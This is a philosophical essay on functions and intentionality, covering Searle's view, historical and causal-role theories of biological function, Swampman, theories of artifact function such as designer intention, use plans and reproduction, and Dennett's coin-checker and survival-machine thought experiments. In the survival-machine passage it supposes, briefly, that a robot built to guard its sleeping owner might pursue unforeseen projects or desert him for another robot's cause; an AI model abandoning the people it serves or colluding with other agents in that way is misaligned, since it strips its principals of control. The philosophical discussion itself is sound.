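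The historical accounts answer one half of Searle's dilemma better than the other. They distinguish the heart's function of pumping from the thumping noise it makes, and a working heart from a faulty one, without relying on anyone's preferences. But they don't show that a faulty heart is bad, so anyone who thinks "malfunction" always implies badness will still agree with Searle.

### Swampman

Searle also objects that what his heart is for can't depend on a theory about how hearts reproduce. He believes Darwin's theory, but says his heart would still function to pump blood if no such theory were true. William Harvey seems to have known what the heart was for when he showed in 1628 that it drives blood round the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

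Millikan can reply that she isn't analysing the ordinary word. Searle doesn't object to a new technical term, but if that is all she offers, it can't refute what he says about functions in the ordinary sense. She could add that people often know that something is so before they know what makes it so. People recognized water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and Harvey might likewise have recognized a function without knowing that it resulted from selection.

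In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues his work. Davidson concluded that Swampman couldn't mean anything by his words, because he had never learned or used them before.

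Swampman's heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but it isn't a copy of earlier hearts in Millikan's sense, because nothing about those hearts explains why it exists. So on the historical accounts, it isn't for pumping, and if it stopped, Swampman would die but his heart wouldn't have malfunctioned. A cardiologist who examined him would find this conclusion baffling, since she would see the same fault as in any other patient and recommend the same operation.

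Millikan had considered an accidental double of this kind in her 1984 book and accepted that it would have no beliefs or intentions and, strictly speaking, no heart or liver. Other features also depend on history, which makes this less absurd than it sounds. A mark that appeared on someone's skin by chance wouldn't be a scar, even if no doctor could tell the difference, because a scar has to be caused by a wound.

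Defenders of the historical accounts can also point out that Swampman will never exist. A theory of hearts might be right about all the real ones and still sound strange when applied to a miracle. However, a similar problem arises in a case that must have happened. The first sea creature with a heart left more young because its heart pumped, but no earlier heart had done this, so on the historical accounts its heart had no function. Its descendants' hearts did have one. It seems odd that only the later hearts had a function when the first heart did the same thing for its owner.

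In Searle's theory, Swampman's heart has the same function as Davidson's, since we would value Swampman's survival too. Searle also thinks that mental states depend on the causal powers of the brain, so he would presumably say that Swampman could actually be thirsty from his first minute in the swamp.

### What the heart does for the body

We could avoid these problems by defining the heart's function without referring to its history. Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that nearly everyone who had written about functions mistakenly thought that a part's function explains why the part is present.

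Cummins starts with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who proposed in 1959 that the function of the heartbeat is to circulate blood because circulation, unlike heart sounds, is necessary for the body to work properly. (Searle would no doubt point to the word "properly".) Hempel saw that this couldn't explain why an animal has a heart. If its blood circulates, we can deduce only that something is moving the blood, and that might be an artificial pump. Ernest Nagel tried to close the gap by treating a part's function as something the system couldn't do without that part. Cummins answers that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, though his right kidney could normally do this alone.

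Cummins thinks these repairs were bound to fail, because a heart's effects don't cause its presence. We can explain why a sundial has an upright pointer by saying what the pointer does, but only because somebody put it there for that reason. If the "pointer" were a piece of a ruined building that had fallen onto a mosaic, people might still tell the time by its shadow, but the shadow wouldn't explain why the piece was there.

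Wright's followers have an answer to this, since the pumping of earlier hearts did help to cause later ones. But Cummins's alternative doesn't depend on that answer. He says that a function explains what the larger system can do. For example, we explain how vertebrates circulate their blood by describing what the heart, the valves and the vessels each contribute. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* quotes his definition. The function of a part *x* in a system S is to do a certain thing, relative to a particular analysis of one of S's capacities, if *x* can do that thing and the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by citing *x*'s ability to do it. Philosophers call this a causal-role function.

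Swampman's heart has the causal-role function of pumping from the start, and so did the first heart to evolve. Harvey was also right about what hearts are for, for the reasons he had.

The drawback of making functions "relative to a particular analysis" is that somebody has to decide which capacity to explain. The heart functions as a pump if we ask how blood carries oxygen to the muscles, but as a noisemaker if we ask how a doctor and a patient together can detect a faulty valve. Weber counts Cummins among the philosophers who think that functions aren't real because they depend on our interests.

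Cummins's account seems to concede less to Searle than it might. The analyst's interests determine which question she asks, but not the answer. If she wants to know how blood reaches the muscles, taking an interest in thumping won't make it part of the explanation. She also doesn't have to value the capacity she chooses, just as the doctor doesn't value the parasite's ability to get into blood cells. But Cummins agrees with Searle that nothing about the heart by itself makes pumping its one true function.

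Cummins's account also has trouble with malfunction. Under his definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. The creature's leaky heart can't pump, so it doesn't have the function of pumping. We can say that it differs from most hearts or that it can't do what hearts do in a textbook description, but someone has to choose the other hearts or the textbook as the standard. In terms of Searle's dilemma, Cummins mostly keeps to causes and gives up the norm.

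### The four questions

According to Wright, Millikan and Neander, the heart's purpose comes from natural selection among ancestral hearts. Cummins thinks it comes from the heart's current role in the body, together with a question someone asks about the body. Searle thinks it comes from the value we place on survival.

If everyone disappeared, wild animals' hearts would keep pumping, as hearts did for hundreds of millions of years before there were people. The historical accounts imply that they would still be *for* pumping. Searle says hearts go on functioning as hearts when nobody is paying attention, but he can't mean that they would have had functions in a world where nobody had ever valued anything. Perhaps he could say that a dinosaur's heart was for pumping by the standard we now apply to it.

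According to historical accounts, a heart fails when it can't do what explains why animals have hearts, whereas on the other accounts it fails when it doesn't meet a standard someone has chosen. The accounts usually agree, but they can disagree about Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a person formed by chance, because his heart has no evolutionary history.

A dog has a great deal to lose when its heart stops, but the heart itself doesn't seem to, since a surgeon can move a heart from one person to another and it makes no difference to the heart whose life it saves. Unlike a thermostat, though, a heart helps to keep itself in repair, because some of the blood it pumps goes to its own muscle, which dies without it. Some philosophers base functions on this kind of self-maintenance instead of on history.

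### What follows for machines

If a surgeon replaces a patient's failing heart with a mechanical pump, and Searle is right, both the heart and the pump have functions only relative to us. Searle himself mentions artificial hearts as cases in which an agentive function replaces a nonagentive one. The pump's function is agentive because people built the pump to use it, which isn't true of the heart. But someone who wants to say that machines get their purposes only from us, while living bodies have purposes of their own, can't rely on Searle's theory of functions.

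If Cummins is right, the pump has the same causal-role function in the patient's body that the heart had, which is to move blood. The homing torpedo's microphones also have a causal-role function, relative to the torpedo's capacity to find ships. Machines can therefore easily have functions of this kind, but these functions don't show whose purpose a machine serves, because they don't depend on where the machine came from or what anyone wants from it.

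The historical accounts apply more readily to machines, because neither Wright's formula nor the first part of Millikan's definition mentions living things. Both require that earlier items had some effect and that later ones exist because of it. A thermostat meets this requirement if the factory keeps copying its design because earlier thermostats of that design kept rooms warm. A one-off device that an inventor has just built has no such ancestors, though it may have a derived function because of what produced it.

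This may not make the thermostat's purpose independent of observers. The factory copies the design because customers buy it, and they buy it because they want warm rooms, so people's attitudes are part of the design's history. The sea creatures' hearts spread without anyone wanting them to. The closest machine equivalent would be one whose copies multiplied because of what they did, not because someone preferred them, as may happen with programs that reproduce inside a computer.

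A machine with a history like that could have an intrinsic purpose in the weaker sense and could malfunction even if nobody were watching, but like a heart, it wouldn't have to want anything.

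## The screwdriver: what gives an artifact its function

A screwdriver has a function but no goal, even in the thin sense in which a thermostat has one, because it doesn't regulate anything or steer towards anything. We can therefore ask where its function comes from without deciding what its behaviour is directed at.

A screwdriver seems to be for driving screws because somebody made it for that job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) defines an artifact as an object that someone has intentionally made for a certain purpose. But people use artifacts for jobs their makers never thought of, and sometimes the new job becomes the main one. Some philosophers therefore think an artifact's function depends on the plans for using it that people pass on to each other. Others think it depends on why people have kept making that kind of artifact.

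### Screwdrivers and coins

Searle holds that people assign screwdrivers their function, but he distinguishes them from money. A ten-dollar bill works as money only because people accept it as money, and almost anything could take its place. A screwdriver works because of its shape and hardness, so a stick of butter wouldn't turn a screw even if we all agreed to treat it as a screwdriver.

Assigning a function therefore can't be enough to make something a screwdriver, because it leaves out the physical structure that makes steel suitable for the job and butter unsuitable. Searle does say that a real screwdriver's "sheer physical features" enable it to do the job. Kroes replies that a coin's physical features also enable it to turn some screws, yet Searle says in a footnote that coins definitely aren't screwdrivers. Adding that a coin works only in some situations doesn't solve the problem,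 because a carpenter's screwdriver is still a screwdriver even though it is useless for repairing a watch.

The designers' intentions may explain why a coin is money and not a screwdriver, but Kroes asks why those intentions should count for more than those of users or manufacturers. If they took priority only by convention, a thing's structure would suit its official function only by luck, which engineers would find hard to believe.

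Kroes also considers whether we could explain an artifact's function without intentions. Saying that a working screwdriver has the function of driving screws might mean only that it will drive them when somebody turns it. But as the tip wears down, a good screwdriver becomes a bad one and eventually stops being a screwdriver. Which stage it has reached depends on whether it still works well enough, and that depends on what people want from it. Kroes concludes that we need both structure and intentions, and that Searle hasn't explained how they fit together.

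Structure alone also can't determine a thing's function, because it gives the thing far too many abilities. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, observes that an electric guitar is equally capable of playing licks and smashing loudspeakers. A musician might sensibly use it for either, but smashing loudspeakers isn't a guitar's function.

### What the designer intended

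The simplest theory is that an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. This explains how a thing can have a function it doesn't perform. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* describes an artifact's intended function as what it is supposed to do, and its failure to do so in certain circumstances as a kind of error.

On this theory, new inventions also have a function from the start. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the example of the first zipper made by its inventor, Gideon Sundback, which was already for fastening two pieces of clothing together. The theory can also distinguish functions from side effects, such as the heat from an ordinary light bulb, which nobody designs the bulb to produce.

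One problem with basing function on the designer's intention is that designers can be foolish. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If only his intention matters, the matchsticks are for space travel, which few people would accept. De Ridder thinks we also need some evidence that things of this kind can do the job.

It can also be hard to tell whose intention counts. Spencer Silver invented the weak glue on Post-it notes while trying to make a very strong one. Artiga takes this to show that what users want may matter more than what the inventor wanted. The case isn't conclusive, because whoever first thought of putting the glue on paper could count as the designer of the notes. But the more people we count as designers, the harder it is to say whose intention determines the function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls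 the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed".

Some versions of the theory also count users' intentions, which risks making functions too easy to create. Artiga imagines sitting in his living room and deciding that the Eiffel Tower is for being a huge bird's nest. To exclude such cases, he requires the person to have some control over the object, such as being able to make, move or change it. Deliberately leaving the object alone can be enough. If Artiga lets plants grow in his garden because his neighbour is allergic to them, the plants have the function of annoying the neighbour.

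If only designers determine an artifact's function, the function depends on what they intended when they designed it, and neither they nor a user can alter it later by changing their minds. If users can determine it too, someone can give a screwdriver the function of propping a window open just by deciding to use it for that, and she can presumably take the function away by changing her mind.

### Plans for using things

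Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with artifacts. They define a use plan as a series of actions for reaching a goal, at least some of which involve handling objects. To make coffee, for example, you pour water into the pot, fill the filter with grounds, and so on. The pot, the filter and the grounds each get their role from the plan.

Their theory tells us when a person is justified in ascribing a function to something. Suppose a decorator says that her screwdriver is for levering the lids off paint tins. According to Houkes and Vermaas, she is justified, relative to her plan for opening tins, if and only if she meets three conditions:

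1. She believes that the screwdriver can lever off lids, and that her plan succeeds partly because it can.
2. She can justify these beliefs by appealing to some body of evidence.
3. Either she has passed the plan on to other people and told them that she holds these beliefs, or she has received the plan from others along with testimony that its designer held them.

In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) call this the ICE theory, after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function it borrows from.

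The second condition excludes the matchstick spacecraft, but it doesn't require every user to be an engineer. De Ridder says a beginner can rely on what someone told her or on the package label, while engineers typically have scientific explanations and prototype tests.

The third condition reflects how we usually find out what things are for. *Knowledge of artefact functions* argues that this knowledge rests mainly on testimony and a social division of labour. The condition also helps separate functions from side effects. People chose cars for transport and told others how to use them that way, but nobody passed on a plan for using cars to pollute the air.

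Houkes and Vermaas count anyone who works out and passes on a use plan as a designer. By their account, Alexander Graham Bell was a designer when he developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. The engineers who adapted it for general communication were also designers, as are parents who find that they can use a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child.

They don't treat all plans as equal. Proper use means following a plan that society has adopted as standard, typically because recognized designers developed it. So they can say that the decorator's screwdriver has the function of opening tins relative to her plan, but is still a screwdriver and not a paint-tin opener. Manufacturers rely on a similar distinction when they refuse to honour a warranty after improper use.

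Broken things are harder for the theory to explain. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his phone. Until De Ridder discovers this, he can justifiably say that the phone is for talking to people at a distance. Afterwards he no longer believes that it can carry his voice, so he doesn't meet the first condition, even though the phone still has that function. His solution is to relax the condition so that he need only believe that the phone *should* have the ability, or would have it if nobody had interfered.

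De Ridder argues that this "should" comes from our being entitled to rely on competent designers. If his car doesn't start, he can complain that it ought to, because engineers built it for transport. If the sound of driving has always put a child to sleep and one day doesn't, he has much less reason to complain, because nobody designed the car for that.

A more general objection is that someone can be justified in ascribing a function to an object and still be wrong. Vaccari (2011) argues that the research programme behind this theory, the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts, has taught us something about how we know artifacts but hasn't given a persuasive account of what they are. Suppose a shop sells a screwdriver-shaped sweet that looks exactly like steel. A customer could meet all three conditions and be justified in saying that it is for driving screws. The theory doesn't tell us whether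 he is right, which we need to know to answer Searle's question of whether functions depend on observers.

The theory makes functions depend on the beliefs of users and on what they and the designers of plans tell one another. One user can introduce a new function if she has good reason to think that her plan works and she passes it on, but she can't change the proper use of screwdrivers by herself. Gouvea discusses the philosopher Amie Thomasson's claim that a solitary human could make a knife. Taken literally, the third condition has the strange implication that this person isn't justified in saying that the knife is for cutting, because she has nobody to tell and nobody told her.

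### What people have gone on making

The reproduction theory treats artifacts the way Millikan and others treated hearts. An artifact's function is the effect that explains why people have kept making things of its kind. People have reproduced umbrellas because earlier ones kept off the rain, so that is their function. Artiga points out that reproduction needn't involve competition between designs. The umbrella in his example would have the same function if it were the only model anyone had ever made.

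The philosopher Beth Preston combined this theory with Cummins's in a 1998 article, *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?*, which distinguishes two kinds of function. A thing's *proper function* is what earlier things of its kind did that led people to reproduce them. Its *system function* is what it now contributes to some larger system, whatever its history. The decorator's screwdriver has the proper function of driving screws, and while she levers at the lid it also has the system function of opening the tin.

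Artiga objects that a hammer now has the function of driving nails twice, once because of its history and once because of what it does. Preston could reply that these are two facts about the hammer, and one can hold without the other. A hammer with a snapped handle keeps its proper function but can no longer contribute to driving nails.

New inventions have no history of copying, so on Preston's account the first zipper had only a system function. On Millikan's theory, it also had a derived proper function. The inventor's intention has the function of getting itself carried out, and it normally does this by leading him to make the thing he has in mind. The first zipper therefore had the derived function of fastening clothes. This brings Millikan close to the designer-intention theory for new inventions. Artiga reports that Preston thinks the notion of a derived function is confused.

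If we set derived functions aside, a screwdriver's proper function depends on the past attitudes of many manufacturers and customers. A user can't alter it by changing her mind. Even if everyone decided tomorrow to use screwdrivers only for opening paint tins, existing screwdrivers would still be for driving screws. Only screwdrivers made later for opening tins would have the new function.

### Five cases

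The table below applies the three theories to five cases. In the designer column, users' intentions don't count. The reproduction column leaves out Millikan's derived functions.

| Case | Designer intention | Use plans | Reproduction history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screwdriver that someone uses to open paint tins | For driving screws | For opening tins, relative to that plan, but its proper use is driving screws | For driving screws; opening tins is only a system function |
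| Pipe cleaners that a factory makes for crafts | For cleaning pipes or for crafts, depending on which designer counts | For crafts, relative to the craft plan | For crafts, once craft sales explain why people keep making them |
| Aspirin that a patient takes to prevent clots | For relieving pain, if the original designer decides | For preventing clots, relative to that plan | For both, if both uses explain why companies keep making it |
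| A prototype that never worked | For what the inventor intended | For that only while someone can justify believing that it works | For nothing |
| An amulet against the evil eye | For protecting the wearer | Not for protection, unless someone can justify believing that it protects | Not for protection, though perhaps for reassurance |

The theories largely agree about the screwdriver. They all allow us to say it is for driving screws, even if the decorator hasn't driven one for years.

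Pipe cleaners show what happens when a new use takes over. They were first made to clean tobacco pipes, but manufacturers now make them in bright colours for children to bend into animals. If the original designer's intention determined their function, a packet of glittery purple pipe cleaners would be for cleaning pipes, and few people would accept that. The intention of whoever designed the purple ones can't settle every case either, because a factory might never have changed the design and just found that all its customers were now schools. Reproduction history accounts for this case better, though it doesn't give an exact date on which the function changed.

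Aspirin causes a similar problem for the designer-intention theory. The theory implies that the tablets are only for pain, but doctors also prescribe them to prevent clots. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish a plan for relieving pain with an occasional high dose from a plan for preventing clots with a lower daily dose. The tablet's function depends on which plan it is used in.

Reproduction history can give each tablet two functions, curing headaches and preventing clots. Suppose someone takes one for a headache and it cures the headache but, because of a peculiarity of her blood, has no effect on clotting. The tablet has failed to perform one of its functions, although she got everything she wanted from it. The use-plan theory avoids this odd result because preventing clots is not part of her plan.

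The failed prototype is the easiest case for the designer-intention theory to explain. Artiga asks us to imagine Sundback with an early zipper that doesn't work yet. Sundback would say that it is for fastening clothes, and that this is why he isn't satisfied with it. In Preston's terms, the prototype has no proper function, because it has no predecessors, and no system function, because it can't fasten anything. It follows that we can't say the prototype fails to do what it is for, a conclusion few inventors would accept.

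On the use-plan theory, Sundback might be justified in ascribing the function until he tests the prototype, but not once he knows it can't work. De Ridder's amendment about interference doesn't help, because nobody has interfered with the prototype. Houkes and Vermaas have suggested that it matters whether someone could repair a badly broken thing. Artiga objects that a thing could then gain a function because somebody invented a new way to repair that kind of damage. He also suspects that the idea of repair already assumes a function to restore.

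### Amulets and other phantom functions

The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people wear for protection against the evil eye. Assuming there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever protected anyone from it. Philosophers call this a phantom function. Another example is the feng shui mirror, which people hang to deflect an energy called qi.

If no amulet has ever protected anyone, protection can't be the effect that explains why people have kept making amulets. A defender of the reproduction theory could say that their function is to reassure the wearer. This might explain why amulets sell, but a woman who learned that hers had only calmed her nerves would probably think it had failed.

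Preston at first gave up trying to account for phantom functions because she thought no theory could fit all our judgments. She later concluded that they refute the reproduction theory and proposed a criterion that allows them to be proper functions. In *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, Holm (2017) argues that the new criterion doesn't explain why an artifact *ought* to perform its function, and that it conflicts with what Preston says about copies of new prototypes. He prefers her earlier view. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* defends the reproduction theory and argues that it can account for phantom functions.

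Houkes and Vermaas hold that an artifact has a function only if we have some reason to think it could perform that function. Artiga replies with the example of a homeopathic remedy that contains about one part of duck liver and heart to 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. Scientists who complain that it doesn't treat illness seem to assume that treating illness is its function. But they may mean only that companies sell it for that purpose. Houkes and Vermaas can accept this claim about the companies' intentions without saying that the remedy itself has the function.

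Artiga's own theory combines intentions with reproduction. In a central case of artifact function, such as a hammer's function of driving nails, someone with control over the thing intends it to have an effect, and people have reproduced things of its kind partly because they had that effect. He thinks that either condition alone is enough for a marginal case, so an amulet can be for protection, but only marginally. He points out that a hammer's function explains its shape, whereas we could predict hardly anything about an amulet's shape from knowing that it was for protection. His theory gives sensible results for all five cases. However, he rejects the requirement that there be some reason to expect the thing to work, so he seems to have to accept that the pile of matchsticks is, marginally, for space travel.

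### How far copying depends on people

Reproduction history might seem to make artifact functions independent of what people think. No individual can change a screwdriver's proper function, and an artifact can have a function that nobody intended. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "latent functions" for effects that help maintain a social system although nobody intends or recognizes them. In Artiga's example, people may carve totem poles because their ancestors did, without knowing that this strengthens the group's identity. If this effect explains why people have kept carving totem poles, then strengthening the group's identity is one of the poles' functions, whatever the carvers think. An anthropologist could discover this function much as Harvey discovered what hearts are for.

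The reply is that the copying depends on people's intentions. Artifacts don't usually copy themselves, so people have to make them, and factories keep making screwdrivers, like thermostats, because customers want what they do. The price of bread similarly depends on what people want, even though no single shopper can change it by changing her mind.

People's beliefs can keep a product being copied even when it doesn't work. Preston's example, which Artiga repeats, is the bug zapper. It is supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes by killing them, but some evidence suggests that it isn't very good at this and may increase the number nearby. Shops can go on selling bug zappers as long as customers believe they work. An animal, by contrast, gets no advantage from a heart that only seems to pump.

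The totem pole shows that the reply has limits. The carvers' intentions explain why the poles exist, but no carver need have intended them to strengthen the group. Reproduction can therefore give an artifact a function that nobody had in mind. As with the thermostat, a function may come from people's attitudes without consisting in them. If the reproduction theory is right, a screwdriver's function doesn't depend on what anyone thinks now, and that function counts as an intrinsic purpose in the weaker sense. Searle could still reply that people's wants and intentions run throughout the history that produced it.

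### The four questions

On each theory, the screwdriver gets its function from people, whether its designers, those who worked out and passed on ways of using it, or generations of manufacturers and customers.

According to the designer-intention and reproduction theories, a screwdriver in a drawer would still be for driving screws if everyone disappeared, because its function depends only on the past. The use-plan theory's answer is less clear, since nobody would be left to ascribe a function. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that a thing might stop being an artifact of a certain kind when the plan for using it becomes impossible to carry out, as when a car is wrecked beyond repair. Without people, the plan for the screwdriver would be impossible to carry out even if the screwdriver was in perfect condition.

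Suppose a screwdriver's tip is so soft that it twists in the first screw. The designer can say it doesn't do what she intended, and the customer can say it doesn't do what the packaging gave him reason to expect. On the reproduction theory, it fails to do what earlier screwdrivers did that led people to make more of them.

A screwdriver is for driving screws, but only the carpenter using it is trying to drive one. If the tip slips out of the screw, the carpenter puts it back, presses harder or fetches a different tool, but nothing is at stake for the screwdriver. For Nahas, an artifact's function, like an organ's, depends on the goal of some agent. Someone who accepts the reproduction theory might disagree with him about where functions come from, but it wouldn't follow that the screwdriver is trying to do anything.

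## The coin-checking device: derived and original intentionality

A screwdriver can fail to do its job, but it can't be mistaken, because it doesn't represent anything. The coin checker in a drinks machine does seem capable of mistakes. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has in some sense mistaken the disc for a coin. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Daniel Dennett used a device like this to argue that our thoughts have meaning in much the same way as a machine's states do.

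### From the United States to Panama

Dennett calls the device a "two-bitser", after "two bits", American slang for a quarter (25 cents). When a customer inserts a quarter, the device responds to its weight, size and material by going into a state Dennett labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We can say that Q means "there is a US quarter here now". But the device sometimes goes into Q when somebody inserts a slug, a piece of metal that passes for a coin, and it sometimes rejects a genuine quarter.

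Physics alone does not make these cases mistakes. Suppose that discs of kind K always put the device into Q. The same laws of nature explain why both K-discs and quarters do this. If Q meant whatever causes it, it would mean "quarter or K-disc", and the device would never be wrong to accept a K-disc. According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because the people who design, own and use it intend it to be one. If K-discs became common, engineers could build a more sensitive device. But no detector is foolproof, and at some point a better one would cost the owners more than they lose to slugs.

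Now suppose somebody moves the device to a drinks machine in Panama. Dennett reports that American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as US quarters, and that a standard vending machine can't distinguish a US quarter from a quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984. The device therefore works in Panama without any adjustment. It goes into the same physical state for all the objects in this table, in both countries, but whether it is right to do so depends on where it is working:

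| What the customer inserts | At work in the United States | At work in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| K-disc | Mistake | Mistake |

It is less obvious when the meaning changes. Suppose the device has spent ten years in Ohio and now receives its first quarter-balboa in Panama. We could say that it has recognized a quarter-balboa or that it has mistaken one for a quarter. Dennett imagines that the device has a counter of accepted coins, which nobody resets for the move, but it is hard to see why that should matter. Nothing else inside the device settles the question either, since the Panamanian government might have ordered an identical one specially for quarter-balboas.

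For Dennett, what the device's response means depends on why the device is there. If the owner of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it is right about the first one. If it arrived by accident, its first response in Panama means nothing, but once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work, its later responses mean "there is a quarter-balboa here now".

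Later in the essay, Dennett gives less weight to the owner's intentions, because the owner may be a fool. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and Dennett thinks we often learn more about what a thing is for by looking at what it does well. He concludes that there needn't be one right answer about what a thing is for or what its states mean. The device supports only a modest version of this conclusion. There may be no right answer about one coin on the device's first afternoon in Panama, but there was one about the coins it accepted in Ohio.

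### Fodor's remark

Dennett first brought up the device in a discussion with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had written a chapter on how a mental state can misrepresent something. Dennett offered the coin checker as a simple case to start from. Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because "John Searle is right about one thing", and that such artifacts have only derived intentionality, which they get from the people who make and use them. This surprised Dennett, who had thought Fodor was on his side against Searle.

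Fodor could accept everything Dennett says about Panama. If the device's states mean only what people use them to mean, their meaning will change when people find a new use for them. Fodor argued that we can't infer anything about thoughts from this.

Dennett illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which look just like horses but belong to a different species. Suppose someone takes Jones there without telling him, and he sees a schmorse. He might wrongly think he is seeing a horse, or rightly think he is seeing one of the local animals. Fodor and Searle hold that there is a fact about what Jones thinks, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett would treat Jones like the coin checker. Once we know his history, his surroundings and how he behaves, there may be nothing more to discover about what he thinks.

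The comparison isn't quite fair, because the coin checker has an owner who can give it a new job and Jones doesn't. Dennett therefore needs something that plays the role for Jones that the designers and owners play for the device. He thinks natural selection does, and he uses another thought experiment to show why.

### The survival machine

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around. Dennett notes that the two strategies correspond roughly to those of plants and animals.

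You can't steer the robot because you will be unconscious. It has to find fuel, detect dangers and make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete or form alliances with other robots. Dennett supposes that it can monitor its own states and tell others what it takes those states to mean. It may spend a century on a project you never foresaw. It may desert you if another robot persuades it to join some other cause.

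If artifacts have only derived intentionality, then the robot's aims are only derived, however sophisticated it is. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described us as "survival machines" for our genes. Genes can't react to a predator or look for food, but the bodies they help to build can. Our aims can also diverge from what would preserve our genes, as when a couple decide not to have children. Dennett's argument seems to go like this:

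1. You built the robot to preserve you, and this is why it has any aims at all.
2. If this origin makes the robot's aims merely derived, it does so no matter how cleverly the robot plans or how far its plans depart from yours.
3. Natural selection built us to preserve our genes, and this is why we have any aims at all.
4. So if the robot's aims are merely derived, ours are too.

The conclusion is conditional, so we can argue from it in either direction. Dennett keeps the assumption that the robot's aims are derived and concludes that ours are too. Someone who is sure that our aims are original could conclude that the robot's might be as well.

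It is also unclear whether all the robot's aims are derived. People gave the coin checker's state its meaning by intending it to indicate quarters, but you had no intentions about the robot's century-long project. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) suggests a way to extend a designer's intentions to cases like this. She discusses Dennett's example of a chess computer that always brings its queen out early, although no instruction in its program mentions this. If the habit follows logically from the design, she says, then the computer was designed to do it. Similarly, our digestive systems are for digesting french fries and chocolate mousse, among other things, even though they did not evolve to digest those foods in particular.

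On this view, if the robot spends a century damming a river to generate electricity, its project may fall under your instruction to find energy. But if it deserts you, its new aim doesn't follow from anything you wanted. We would then have to say either that this aim is only a way of talking about the robot's behaviour, or that the robot has an aim that didn't come from you.

### Where the borrowing stops

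Searle replies that if anything has derived intentionality, something must have original intentionality, because derivation has to end somewhere. A road sign gets its meaning from the intentions of the people who put it up. If their intentions were about the road only because of somebody else's intentions, we could ask what made that person's intentions about the road, and so on.

Dennett traces the coin checker's intentionality to its designers, and theirs to natural selection. Searle objects that natural selection has no intentions from which ours could derive. In his view, Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from evolution, so we no longer have to suppose that anyone or anything was trying to produce eyes or hearts.

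Dennett recognises that when we call genes "selfish", we are only speaking as if they wanted something, and he asks, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. Hearts spread because they circulated blood, not because of their rhythm, even though nothing thought circulation would be useful. Dennett calls this "what Mother Nature had in mind". He thinks it is the right place for the regress to stop, because otherwise we would be explaining minds by appealing to another mind.

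Fodor (1996) argued in *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything Dennett could derive from evolutionary adaptation, and that Dennett's assumptions about how minds evolved might be false anyway. One of his objections was that natural selection involves no representation. In *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), Dennett answered that Fodor had missed the chief beauty of Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how meaning can come from the meaningless in small steps, just as it explains how living things can come from non-living ones.

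Dennett seems right that meaning could have begun gradually, as French did. Children who grow up speaking French learn it from people who already speak it, yet the language didn't exist two and a half thousand years ago, and no child was the first to speak it. But a gradual beginning doesn't show that our intentionality is derived. If the aboutness of our thoughts developed out of processes that weren't about anything, then we didn't borrow it from anyone, and it is original in Searle's sense.

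"Derived" therefore seems to have two meanings in this debate. It can mean that a thing borrows its intentionality from somebody else's intentions, or that something outside the thing explains why it has any. The coin checker's intentionality is derived in both senses. If Dennett is right about evolution, ours is derived only in the second. Nanay makes a similar objection in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006). His shirt is white partly because he managed not to spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from his carefulness.

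*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) adds that it doesn't matter here whether thoughts come before language. If thoughts got their content from words, the words' content wouldn't derive from thoughts, so there would still be non-derived content, which Dennett says can't exist.

Searle also has a reply to the survival machine that doesn't depend on the regress. He thinks an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think, so he can accept that origins make no difference. He can then say that the robot has no real aims because it is the wrong sort of physical system. Dennett's argument is more effective against someone who dismisses the robot just because it is an artifact. But Searle then has to say which causal powers matter, and looking at neurons doesn't by itself show which ones do.

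### What natural selection can explain

Dennett's argument also requires that natural selection explain why we have the minds we have. Nanay points out that this is controversial among philosophers of biology. The American philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only the daughter has a new and useful mutation. The son dies young, and the daughter has a child who inherits the mutation. The mutation and its inheritance explain why the child has the trait, and the son's death seems irrelevant.

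Karen Neander replied that selection does help explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. This sounds right for something as complicated as an eye, which needs many mutations. By making each useful mutation common, selection makes it more likely that the next will occur in an animal that already has the earlier ones.

Even if Neander is right, Nanay sees a difference between selection and a designer. When a manufacturer designs a type of corkscrew for opening bottles, each corkscrew of that type has that function. But natural selection favoured our ancestors' hearts and minds, so we need a reason to count ours as the same type. Appealing to their function would be circular, because their function is what we want to explain. We can't rely on shape either, since a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.

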